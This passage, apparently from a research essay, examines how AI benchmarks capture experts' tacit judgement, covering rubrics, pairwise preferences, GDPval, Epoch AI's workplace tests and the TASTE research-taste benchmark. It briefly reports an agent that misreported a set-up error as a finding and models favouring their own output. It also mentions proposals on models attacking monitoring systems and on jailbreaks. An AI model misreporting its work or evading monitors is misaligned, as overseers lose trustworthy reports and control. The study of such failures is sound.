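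The best evidence comes from a similar test, *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for which 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with around 15 to 60 criteria each. The same professionals then judged whether answers from three AI models met each criterion. Two more experts from the same field repeated a sample of 1,127 of these judgements, and agreement was close to perfect (Fleiss' kappa = 0.912).

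The management researchers in Gong's study, by contrast, hardly agreed about whole research ideas. The fields and questions were different, but much of the contrast probably comes from the format. Experts who disagree about whether a report is good can still agree on whether it mentions a company's credit rating. Writing criteria moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, when somebody decides what to include and how many points it is worth. Graders can therefore apply a rubric very consistently even if it doesn't measure quality especially well. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which suggests that writing them was not easy.

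Automated graders did less well. Wang and colleagues measured how closely a grader's verdicts matched the experts' and subtracted a penalty for favouring one model's answers over another's. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2%, where 100% would mean perfect agreement and no favouritism. This score isn't directly comparable with kappa, which uses a different scale. Current models are probably better graders than those of 2025.

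Random grading errors can change the result of a single task, but most of them would cancel out over 750 tasks. Suppose a grader misjudges one criterion in ten, and a task has 25 equally weighted criteria. The task's score would typically be off by about 6 points, enough to turn many narrow passes into failures and many narrow failures into passes.

A grader's bias towards particular models doesn't cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that letting graders reason for longer usually improved their agreement with experts, but also made them more biased towards particular models, generally OpenAI's o3. This matters when a company uses one of its own models to compare its products with a competitor's, as OpenAI does when it grades HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4. A bias of two or three points would not change the order at the top of the LifeSciBench table, but it could easily reverse the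 positions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are 0.4 points apart.

### Rules that experts follow but don't state

All of this assumes that experts have to write the criteria themselves. The study of mathematics tutors by Cho and colleagues tests whether a language model can instead write the criteria by examining what the experts did.

The material consisted of excerpts from real online lessons with children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and was paired with what a novice tutor had said next and what an expert would have said. GPT-4o read 320 of these and wrote out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their accounts into three steps, which served as a comparison.

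Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to five groups. The final analysis included 456 people. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o rated how useful and how caring the replies were, each from 0 to 10. The gap in the table is the average expert rating minus the average novice rating, after statistical adjustment.

| Guidance the novices received | People | Gap |
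|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without any examples | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps GPT-4o inferred from examples | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from examples, in any number | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group beat the group with the interview-based steps by about half a point, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for its difference from the experts runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so it may have done somewhat worse or somewhat better than they did.

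This is weaker evidence for Polanyi than it first appears. The experts' behaviour seemed to contain something that their own account had left out but that could still be written down. However, nearly all of the advantage over the interview-based steps came from the ratings for caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was about 0.2 points and could easily be chance. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps was to acknowledge the child's effort, and around 60% of the replies in that group began with something like "Good try". The interview-based steps mentioned encouragement only as one option in a long list.

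So GPT-4o may have found a better way of presenting advice that experts could already give. The results for the other groups partly support this. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had inferred from the same examples into three steps, its advice was no better than the experts' own. But a longer list wasn't enough by itself, since the nine steps it wrote without examples did no better.

When GPT-4o answered the children, its replies were about as good overall with general tips from a college's training page for tutors as with the steps inferred from examples. With the tips, its replies scored as well or better on caring but 0.4 points lower on usefulness, and 0.6 points lower with a second set of general tips. The gap in usefulness suggests that GPT-4o learned something specific to teaching mathematics from the examples. Nobody tried giving human novices the general tips, so it isn't clear whether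 this knowledge would have helped them too.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o graded its own replies, and it rated those it wrote using the inferred steps above the experts'. The main findings still held when xAI's Grok did the rating, and the pattern was similar when two Claude models went through the whole procedure for GPT-4o's replies to children. Experienced tutors also rated 40 replies. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more. The study also didn't measure whether any child learned more.

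The method needs a reasonably capable model and enough examples. Steps inferred from one to three lessons were unreliable, and the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku produced steps worse than the experts' own. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so they might find subtler patterns.

### What a model could make explicit

Inference from examples should work best for relational tacit knowledge, especially habits that experts have never noticed. If Charlie Low's reaction times had been in a spreadsheet with her results, a model could have found that the longer reactions worked better, without anyone asking her. But the habit has to be recorded. A model given only finished decisions can't learn that a scientist tapped the tube first, or that she looked at a file and rightly ignored it.

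Somatic skill is mostly out of reach for the same reason, although recordings like Transfyr's could capture some of what is missing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, takes a small step in this direction with 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including ambiguous images. The tasks test whether a model can interpret messy evidence that hasn't been cleaned up for publication, but not whether it could produce that evidence.

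Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest case to judge. Praising a child's effort before correcting a mistake is partly a convention about how adults should treat children, and GPT-4o learned it from a few hundred examples. A model can evidently state some of a community's standards if enough of the members' decisions follow them. It would have more trouble with a standard that is changing, or a case unlike any in the examples, because past decisions don't determine what the community would decide next.

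The same approach could improve rubrics. A tester could collect answers to the Alzheimer's task that drug developers had accepted and rejected, and have a model work out what separated them, instead of asking whoever wrote the task what a good answer contains. That might reveal that drug developers care a great deal about an answer's verdict and very little about T cells. But even criteria written by language models missed part of the preferences that Spangher and colleagues studied. To capture the rest, a tester has to use the experts' judgments directly.

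## Experts judging whole pieces of work: law and office work

The simplest way to use experts' judgements directly is to show an expert two pieces of work and ask which is better. Testers call the answer a pairwise preference. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can score either one alone. Examiners have since used pairwise comparison to mark essays.

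A single preference between two pieces of work doesn't show how much better the preferred one is or whether either is any good, so testers collect many preferences and combine them.

### From choices to a ranking

The usual way to combine them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each piece of work a strength and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

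Suppose 30 lawyers compare three drafts of a contract clause and vote like this:

| Pair | Votes | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 67% |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 67% |
| A against C | 24 to 6 | 80% |

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly. The model then gives A a 4/6 chance of beating B, B a 2/3 chance of beating C and A a 4/5 chance of beating C. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, written θ, and make the values add up to zero. Here θ is 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C, and the formula becomes:

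P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) ÷ (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply that A wins 80% of the time. This saves a lot of work because the experts need to judge only some of the 4,950 possible pairs in a set of 100 drafts.

Real votes rarely fit this neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose the lawyers had split 15 to 15 on A and C, perhaps because C contained a useful clause that A lacked. The best-fitting strengths would give A a 56% chance of beating B and a 61% chance of beating C, although the actual votes were 67% and 50%. The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. It therefore produces a tidy ranking even when experts are weighing several qualities against one another, and the ranking doesn't show that conflict.

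### JudgmentBench: 51 lawyers and two methods

The most direct comparison of preferences with rubrics comes from law, where there is often no correct answer to check the work against. Even the result of a case is a poor guide to how well a lawyer wrote, because a strong brief can lose when the facts favor the other side.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. One task is to revise an indemnification clause (a promise to cover the other side's losses) in the client's favour. Another is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. Unlike the criteria OpenAI published for LifeSciBench, these rubrics also subtract points, for example for invented facts or irrelevant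 material.

To see which method works better, the team needed answers whose quality it knew in advance. It had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions set the level for six qualities, including precision, depth of analysis and willingness to take a position. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the differences between the answers resembled those in the work of junior lawyers.

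The team recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each of the three levels and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and never used both on the same task, so the study can't show how often a lawyer's scores contradicted that lawyer's own preferences. It measures how well each method put the three levels in the intended order.

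| | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in which the higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would put the higher level ahead in 50% of pairs. To calculate the rank correlation, the team pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 is about equal to one such swap on five or six of the 30 tasks and otherwise perfect orders. The rubrics' average of 0.150 is not much better than a random order would give.

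The correlations make the difference between the methods look bigger than it was for any one lawyer. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 preferences. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. So preferences work well when a tester can collect many of them, but a single lawyer's choice is wrong about one time in three.

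More graders would not necessarily have made the rubrics better at distinguishing the levels. Averaging more scores makes the result more precise, but these rubrics seem to have measured something that hardly differed between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Intermediate answers evidently contained most of the points that excellent ones did. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

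One explanation is that lawyers recognise qualities in a document that nobody could have listed. Another is that these lists left out some qualities they could have included, such as taking a clear position. In the study by Spangher and Huang's team, written criteria captured a high share of legal preferences, which somewhat favours the second explanation. JudgmentBench provides good evidence that Harvey's 30 rubrics separate these answers poorly, but much weaker evidence that lawyers' standards can't be written down.

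It also doesn't show which method is more reliable. Because there were 50 versions of each answer, lawyers seldom judged the same ones. In the 206 cases where their rubric scores overlapped, agreement was moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For preferences, the team could check only whether lawyers favoured the same level of quality, usually in different answers. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. The two figures can't be compared because they measure different things.

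### Were the lawyers rewarding length?

The better answers were also longer. A typical excellent answer had about twice as many words as an intermediate one, and always picking the longer of two answers would have selected the higher level in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers chose the higher level much less often than that, so they were not simply choosing the longer answer. They also didn't become steadily more likely to choose the higher level as the difference in length grew.

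To find out how much length mattered, Yang's team brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 judgements. Each judgement compared an excellent answer that the lawyer had seen before with a new version of the weaker answer, now the longer of the two. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,500, the new version would have about 2,500. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answers 70.3% of the time. After the change, that fell to 43.7%.

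A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent answers exactly as much as being shorter hurt them:

- Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the advantage was therefore associated with length. Under this model, lawyers would have picked the excellent answer 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

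The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer answers. The extra words could cover an exception the client needs to know about, and Claude may have produced better work when told to write more. But 57% is close to the 54.2% that the rubrics achieved. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up collected only preferences and longer answers may have helped the rubric scores too. Still, the advantage of preferences over rubrics could be much smaller among answers of equal length.

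The time saved should be treated with the same caution, because two minutes is not long to read two legal documents, even for someone who has seen one of them in an earlier pair. Yang and colleagues accept that some of the speed may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer.

Preferences did better at every level of experience, but their advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. This is a reason to doubt that the advantage came from tacit knowledge, because the most experienced lawyers should then have gained the most from putting the rubric aside. A simpler explanation, which the team also considers, is that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one, whoever does it.

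### Automated judges and commercial partners

The team also had eight language models judge the answers as the lawyers had. All eight put the higher level ahead more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with a rubric. This suggests that preferences are better for automated grading too, but not that the models agreed with the lawyers. The quality ranking implied by GPT-5.4's comparisons had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking. Since the lawyers' pooled preferences almost matched the intended order, GPT-5.4 must often have differed from both.

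A smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, came closer to the lawyers, at 0.611. With 30 tasks and three levels, this may be partly luck, but the more capable model isn't necessarily the better substitute for an expert. Both models agreed with the lawyers less when everyone used rubrics (0.200 for GPT-5.4 and 0.242 for the smaller model). Penalties were part of the problem for GPT-5.4, because better answers earned more points but also lost more. Ignoring the penalties improved its ordering substantially.

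Two companies with commercial interests took part. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics. Snorkel AI, which provides data and evaluation to AI developers, recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers, and the other 11 took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. Each company has one employee among the authors, and the other seven authors are at Stanford University. Snorkel stands to gain if developers decide they need more expert comparisons. The result reflects poorly on Harvey's rubrics, so Harvey had less reason to welcome it.

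Snorkel AI's announcement, *JudgmentBench* (2026), overstates the study's design. It describes the same experts giving both kinds of judgement on the same items, but each lawyer used only one method on a given task. It also values the lawyers' time at about $242,000, equivalent to 242 hours at $1,000 an hour. The revised paper uses a rate of $125 an hour for the lawyers Snorkel recruited and gives a total of $48,500. The team has published the tasks, judgements and code, so outsiders can check the findings.

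### GDPval: comparison with a professional

JudgmentBench compares AI answers only with one another, so it can't show whether even the best of them would satisfy a client. A tester can get closer to that by comparing an AI answer with a professional's work. OpenAI did this on a large scale in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

The test covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task took the professionals seven hours, and the longest took several weeks.

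OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, for blind comparisons. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so these graders probably read the work much more closely than the lawyers in JudgmentBench did.

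The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised an AI model's style could have marked its work up or down for that reason alone.

Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, people choosing at random between two pieces would agree 50% of the time, so this is only moderately good. It could come about in very different ways:

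- Every comparison is fairly hard, and each grader independently has an 82% chance of choosing the better piece. Two graders then agree with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.71.
- In 42% of comparisons the better piece is obvious and everyone agrees. In the other 58% the graders are tossing a coin, and agree half the time. This also gives 71%.

In the first case, adding graders would gradually show which work is better. In the second, it would not help on more than half of the tasks, because the profession has no shared view of which work is better. The podcast Justified Posteriors takes the figure as a sign that taste plays a large part in office work. That may be right, but graders could also disagree because some missed an error in a long spreadsheet. To tell these explanations apart, many graders would have to compare the same pair, to see whether they come to favor one piece or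 stay divided.

OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but the grader could still be biased towards particular models, as ProfBench's graders were. Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard it as a full substitute for experts.

In the first results, from 2025, experts rated the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Several generations of models have appeared since, and OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. That is clear progress in two months, but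 the gain alone doesn't show how often Astra's work now beats a professional's, and outsiders can't run the internal test to find out.

The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison using real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the test launched. An older model than Fable 5 scored 47.6% on GDPval, which shows that the result of a comparison with professionals depends heavily on the projects chosen, and neither score measures the share of human work that AI can do.

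GDPval's choice of tasks also limits what it can show about tacit knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that need a lot of it, along with those that require talking to other people or using a company's own software. Each request gives the full context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. When OpenAI removed some of the context, models did worse. So GDPval mostly leaves out the relational knowledge people pick up inside a particular organisation. The grading still relies on collective tacit knowledge, because the experts draw on their sense of what their profession counts as good work.

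### What a preference leaves out

With only a preference, a developer can't see why an answer won or lost, while a rubric at least shows which criteria it failed, so someone can fix the fault or dispute the criterion. OpenAI asked GDPval's graders to justify their choices and sorted the explanations to see why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 mainly because of its formatting. These explanations are useful, but Polanyi's examples suggest some caution, since people can be sure of a judgement and mistaken about what led them to it.

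Graders' preferences can also reward polish. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work and view its files as images before submitting them. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt contained no knowledge specific to any occupation. Good presentation is part of office work, but graders notice a crooked table at once and may never notice a wrong assumption deep in a workbook.

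Win rates also count every loss the same. Justified Posteriors points out that 2.7% of the tasks the AI lost involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A firm might accept a model that often writes slightly dull reports but not one that occasionally recommends fraud, yet the two could have the same win rate. Harvey's newer legal benchmark, LAB-AA, is stricter about serious errors. According to IBTimes UK, work passes on its main measure only if it meets every requirement, and a material factual error, such as an invented citation, brings the score to zero. This deals with fatal errors, but someone again has to state the requirements in advance.

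The result depends on who is judging. JudgmentBench's lawyers differed widely in how much better they did with preferences than with rubrics, and all work under American conventions. A partner, a client and a judge might rank the same three briefs differently, each for good reasons. The Bradley-Terry model would combine their votes into one ranking that may suit none of them. Testers who want to measure a community's standards have to decide whose standards count before they collect votes.

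### Epoch AI's test of its own work

An employer finds that last problem easier, because it already decides every week whether work is good enough. The research group Epoch AI has used its own standards to test whether models could do its staff's jobs. It began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to get AI agents to do some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, although he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for more subjective evaluation of this kind, because conventional benchmarks keep running into the same limits.

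Epoch then extended the idea to more of its work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The grading does use a rubric, but the rubric lists what Epoch would check in an employee's work, and only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. This is much stricter than LifeSciBench's pass mark of 70%, and an answer with a fatal error can't pass if the rubric covers that error.

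Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the items they met may have been the easy ones. Every piece would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

Some of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The style is a small case of collective tacit knowledge, because the model had to work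 out what the examples had in common.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in a study it published on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. This result partly reflects how Epoch selects tasks. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it retires each task that a model masters, only tasks that no model has mastered will remain. The number of tasks Epoch has had to retire would be a better sign of progress.

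The difference between the two leading models is more informative. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Epoch's hand grading gave Fable 82% and Astra 65%. Automatically marked benchmarks evidently miss something that matters to this employer. With only 11 tasks, though, a couple of bad results can change the average a lot. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error would be about 6 points (20 ÷ √11). A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

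It also might not hold for another employer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on Harvey's LAB-AA. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the two results could both be correct, because a model might be excellent at meeting stated requirements and weaker at choosing its own. Harvey's tasks come with detailed briefs that state what the work must contain, whereas some of Epoch's require the model to decide what is worth doing.

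The weaknesses Epoch found in November fit this explanation. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. On a more clearly defined job, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee.

Models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious obstacle to cutting the cost of such tests by having models do the comparisons instead of experts. It also limits how far a model can improve its work without help, since a model that can't identify why the designer's chart is better can't use the difference to revise its own.

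## TASTE: a test of judgement about research proposals

Some of Epoch AI's tasks required a model to decide what to investigate. This skill is often called research taste, the ability to tell which questions, projects and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. A scientist with good taste may reject an idea within minutes but struggle to explain why. In Collins's terms, taste is largely collective tacit knowledge, though some of it is relational, such as knowing that another group tried the idea and failed.

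Taste matters for automating research because models can already write code, run experiments and produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes agents whose other skills exceeded their taste. Its team gave them six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents proposed some directions that expert reviewers found impressive, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

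Choosing good projects is especially hard in AI safety research, because much of it concerns future systems and often no measurement can show whether a project helped. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can at least recognise the proposals that safety researchers prefer. Joren and Benton work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Baig did the research in its four-month Fellows Program.

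### From 5,360 drafts to 92 pairs

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred questions that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of its own, for a total of 67. One question is what research could help anticipate attacks on a monitoring system that nobody has designed a test for.

Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, or 5,360 in all. Models narrowed these to three proposals for each of 45 questions, based partly on how closely they resembled the human-written proposals. The models also edited each one to about 250 words. One proposal for the monitoring question was to measure whether a model attacks more successfully after seeing records of its earlier sessions, which might reveal clues such as response delays.

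Ten researchers with between six months and four years' experience in AI safety judged the 135 proposals. Four of them worked on each question:

1. Working alone, each researcher gave the three proposals overall scores from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
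3. Each researcher revised their scores and confidence.

This took about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

The team made each test item from two proposals that the same researcher had scored, whether or not the proposals answered the same question. It kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The correct answer is the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

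### How far the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues checked these answers against the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Judgements checked | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All judgements, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |
| The 50 final pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

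So before the discussion, knowing which proposal one researcher preferred told you almost nothing about what another would prefer.

The 77% is an estimate because often nobody else had scored both proposals when they answered different questions. The team took one researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead, ignoring ties. This probably understates agreement slightly. If a harsh scorer gives the better proposal 2 and a generous scorer gives the worse one 3, that counts as a disagreement, even though both scorers might have preferred the better proposal. The 83% avoids this problem but covers fewer pairs. Both figures have a margin of error of about ten points.

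The team credits part of the rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to the discussions, but the evidence for this is weak. Agreement among strongly confident judgements was already 59% before discussion, so counting only these judgements accounts for six of the 15 points. The other nine points are based on about 70 comparisons at each stage and could be due to chance. For judgements with weak or medium confidence, agreement fell after discussion.

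The answers also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79. A model's score therefore mostly measures how well it predicts the preferences of three people.

### What 92 pairs can show

The team tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

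For a model that guesses, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of the time, a guesser would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored 60%, with 55 correct answers, and a guesser would do at least that well about 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence that it was doing better than guessing if it were the only model tested. But if 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would get 55 or more. The scores also vary about as much as guesses would, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. So the league table gives almost no reason to think that any of these models is better than another.

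The test is more useful for comparing models with researchers. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers' 77% is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap is wider for every other model.

A comparison of two models depends on the pairs where their answers differ. If they differ on 30 pairs, one model must be right on at least 21 of them for its lead to be statistically significant, which means a lead of about 13 points. Fable 5's nine-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to be significant.

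The true uncertainty is even larger, because four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and a model that misjudges one of them can get several pairs wrong. Without those 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56% to 40%, while Fable 5 scores 62%. The results also depend on how the instructions are worded. The main results come from asking models to predict a particular researcher's scores. When the team instead asked models for their own opinions, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5, which stayed at 60%.

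Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the team let it reason for longer. With longer reasoning, it also improved by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

To see what these percentages might mean in practice, imagine a knock-out contest between eight proposals. The best one has to win three comparisons. A judge who is right 77% of the time would pick it 46% of the time (0.77³). One who is right 60% of the time would pick it 22% of the time, and a guesser 12.5%. (This treats every comparison as equally hard.)

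The models did worse than the researchers, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because each model worked alone, while the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores.

### Answering the question too well

In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, and in the other 18 they answer the same one. Fable 5 did much better on the first group:

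| | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 76% | 82% |
| Fable 5, shown the questions | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, not shown the questions | 61% | 47% |

Its headline score of 60% combines its answers with and without the questions.

When shown the question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on the same-question pairs, and several scored 22%. A model that scores 22% would score 78% if all its answers were reversed, so these models were probably responding to a real difference between the proposals but favouring the worse proposal because of it. Their explanations suggest that the difference was how directly each proposal answered the question. They often preferred the more direct one, although the instructions said that every proposal answered the question well enough and that judges should concentrate on the idea itself. Directness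 decided 42% of the models' choices on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points, although with 18 pairs that is only about three more correct answers per model.

The 69% is Fable 5's most impressive result, more than three standard errors above chance and statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' 76%. Baig and colleagues cite it as a reason to think future models could close the gap. But it comes from the most favorable of several ways to divide the results, and Fable 5 scored eight points lower on the same pairs without the questions. Fable 5 did worst at choosing between several answers to the same question, which a research manager would often need to do.

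### The cases that the filter removes

Using only confident judgements with a wide gap in scores raises agreement but may remove the cases where taste matters most. Seeing that a strong proposal is better than a hopeless one takes little taste. Research groups argue about the close calls, and half the readers of an original idea may think it is a mistake.

Baig and colleagues use the filter because human judgement has to stand in for the truth when nothing else can, and when people disagree it is unclear what the truth is. The filter also has a practical justification. If researchers agree with one another only 53% of the time, an experienced researcher would score about 53% on a test made from their unfiltered preferences. That is barely better than chance, so the scores could not be used to tell good judges from bad ones.

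Whether the filter removes noise or taste depends on why the researchers disagreed. The team used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 37% of them, someone had misread a proposal or did not know about earlier work, or the text or the question was unclear. A good test should leave these out. Another 44% were disagreements about taste itself, in which the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems and techniques would behave, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

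One discussion concerned jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. One researcher wanted to begin by checking whether jailbreaks leave any detectable trace, because this was the simplest first step. The other thought that was "just executing the prompt" and preferred a more novel proposal. They still disagreed after talking it over. Either could be right, and a test that drops such cases can't show whether a model would choose the simpler proposal or the more novel one.

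Some disputed pairs remained after filtering. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the official answer. Fable 5 scored 56% on these and 64% on the 63 pairs where the others backed the official answer. Disputed answers therefore explain little of its shortfall, since it got more than a third of the undisputed pairs wrong.

Few of the 50 proposals in the final test were very good. Two received a 5, six received a 4, and most received a 2 or 3. So TASTE mainly measures whether a model can tell weak ideas from passable ones. A model that fails at this is unlikely to be good at choosing between strong ideas, but passing doesn't show that a model can do so.

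The way the team chose the proposals probably also made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had already discarded the drafts it rated lowest, so most flaws it could easily detect were gone before the researchers saw the proposals. The remaining differences are ones that similar models tend to miss. Models might do considerably better at sorting unfiltered proposals.

### Good judgement or shared fashion

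The ten researchers came from two organisations, a fellowship called MATS and a research centre called Constellation. Their instructions described a 5 as the sort of idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. The researchers who checked the answers came from the same small group, so we can't tell from their agreement whether they can all see which ideas are good or have all absorbed the same opinions. The script concordance test has the same problem when specialists check other specialists' answers.

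A side experiment by Baig and colleagues hints that the researchers were rewarding novelty more than importance. Five models were asked which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. Their novelty picks correlated with the researchers' choices at between 0.36 and 0.51, and their importance picks at only 0.07 to 0.23. But when the models chose the better proposal overall, their choices depended mostly on importance and hardly at all on novelty. The researchers' preference for novelty may be good taste, since repeating known work adds little, but it may also reflect boredom with topics that a small community has discussed too often.

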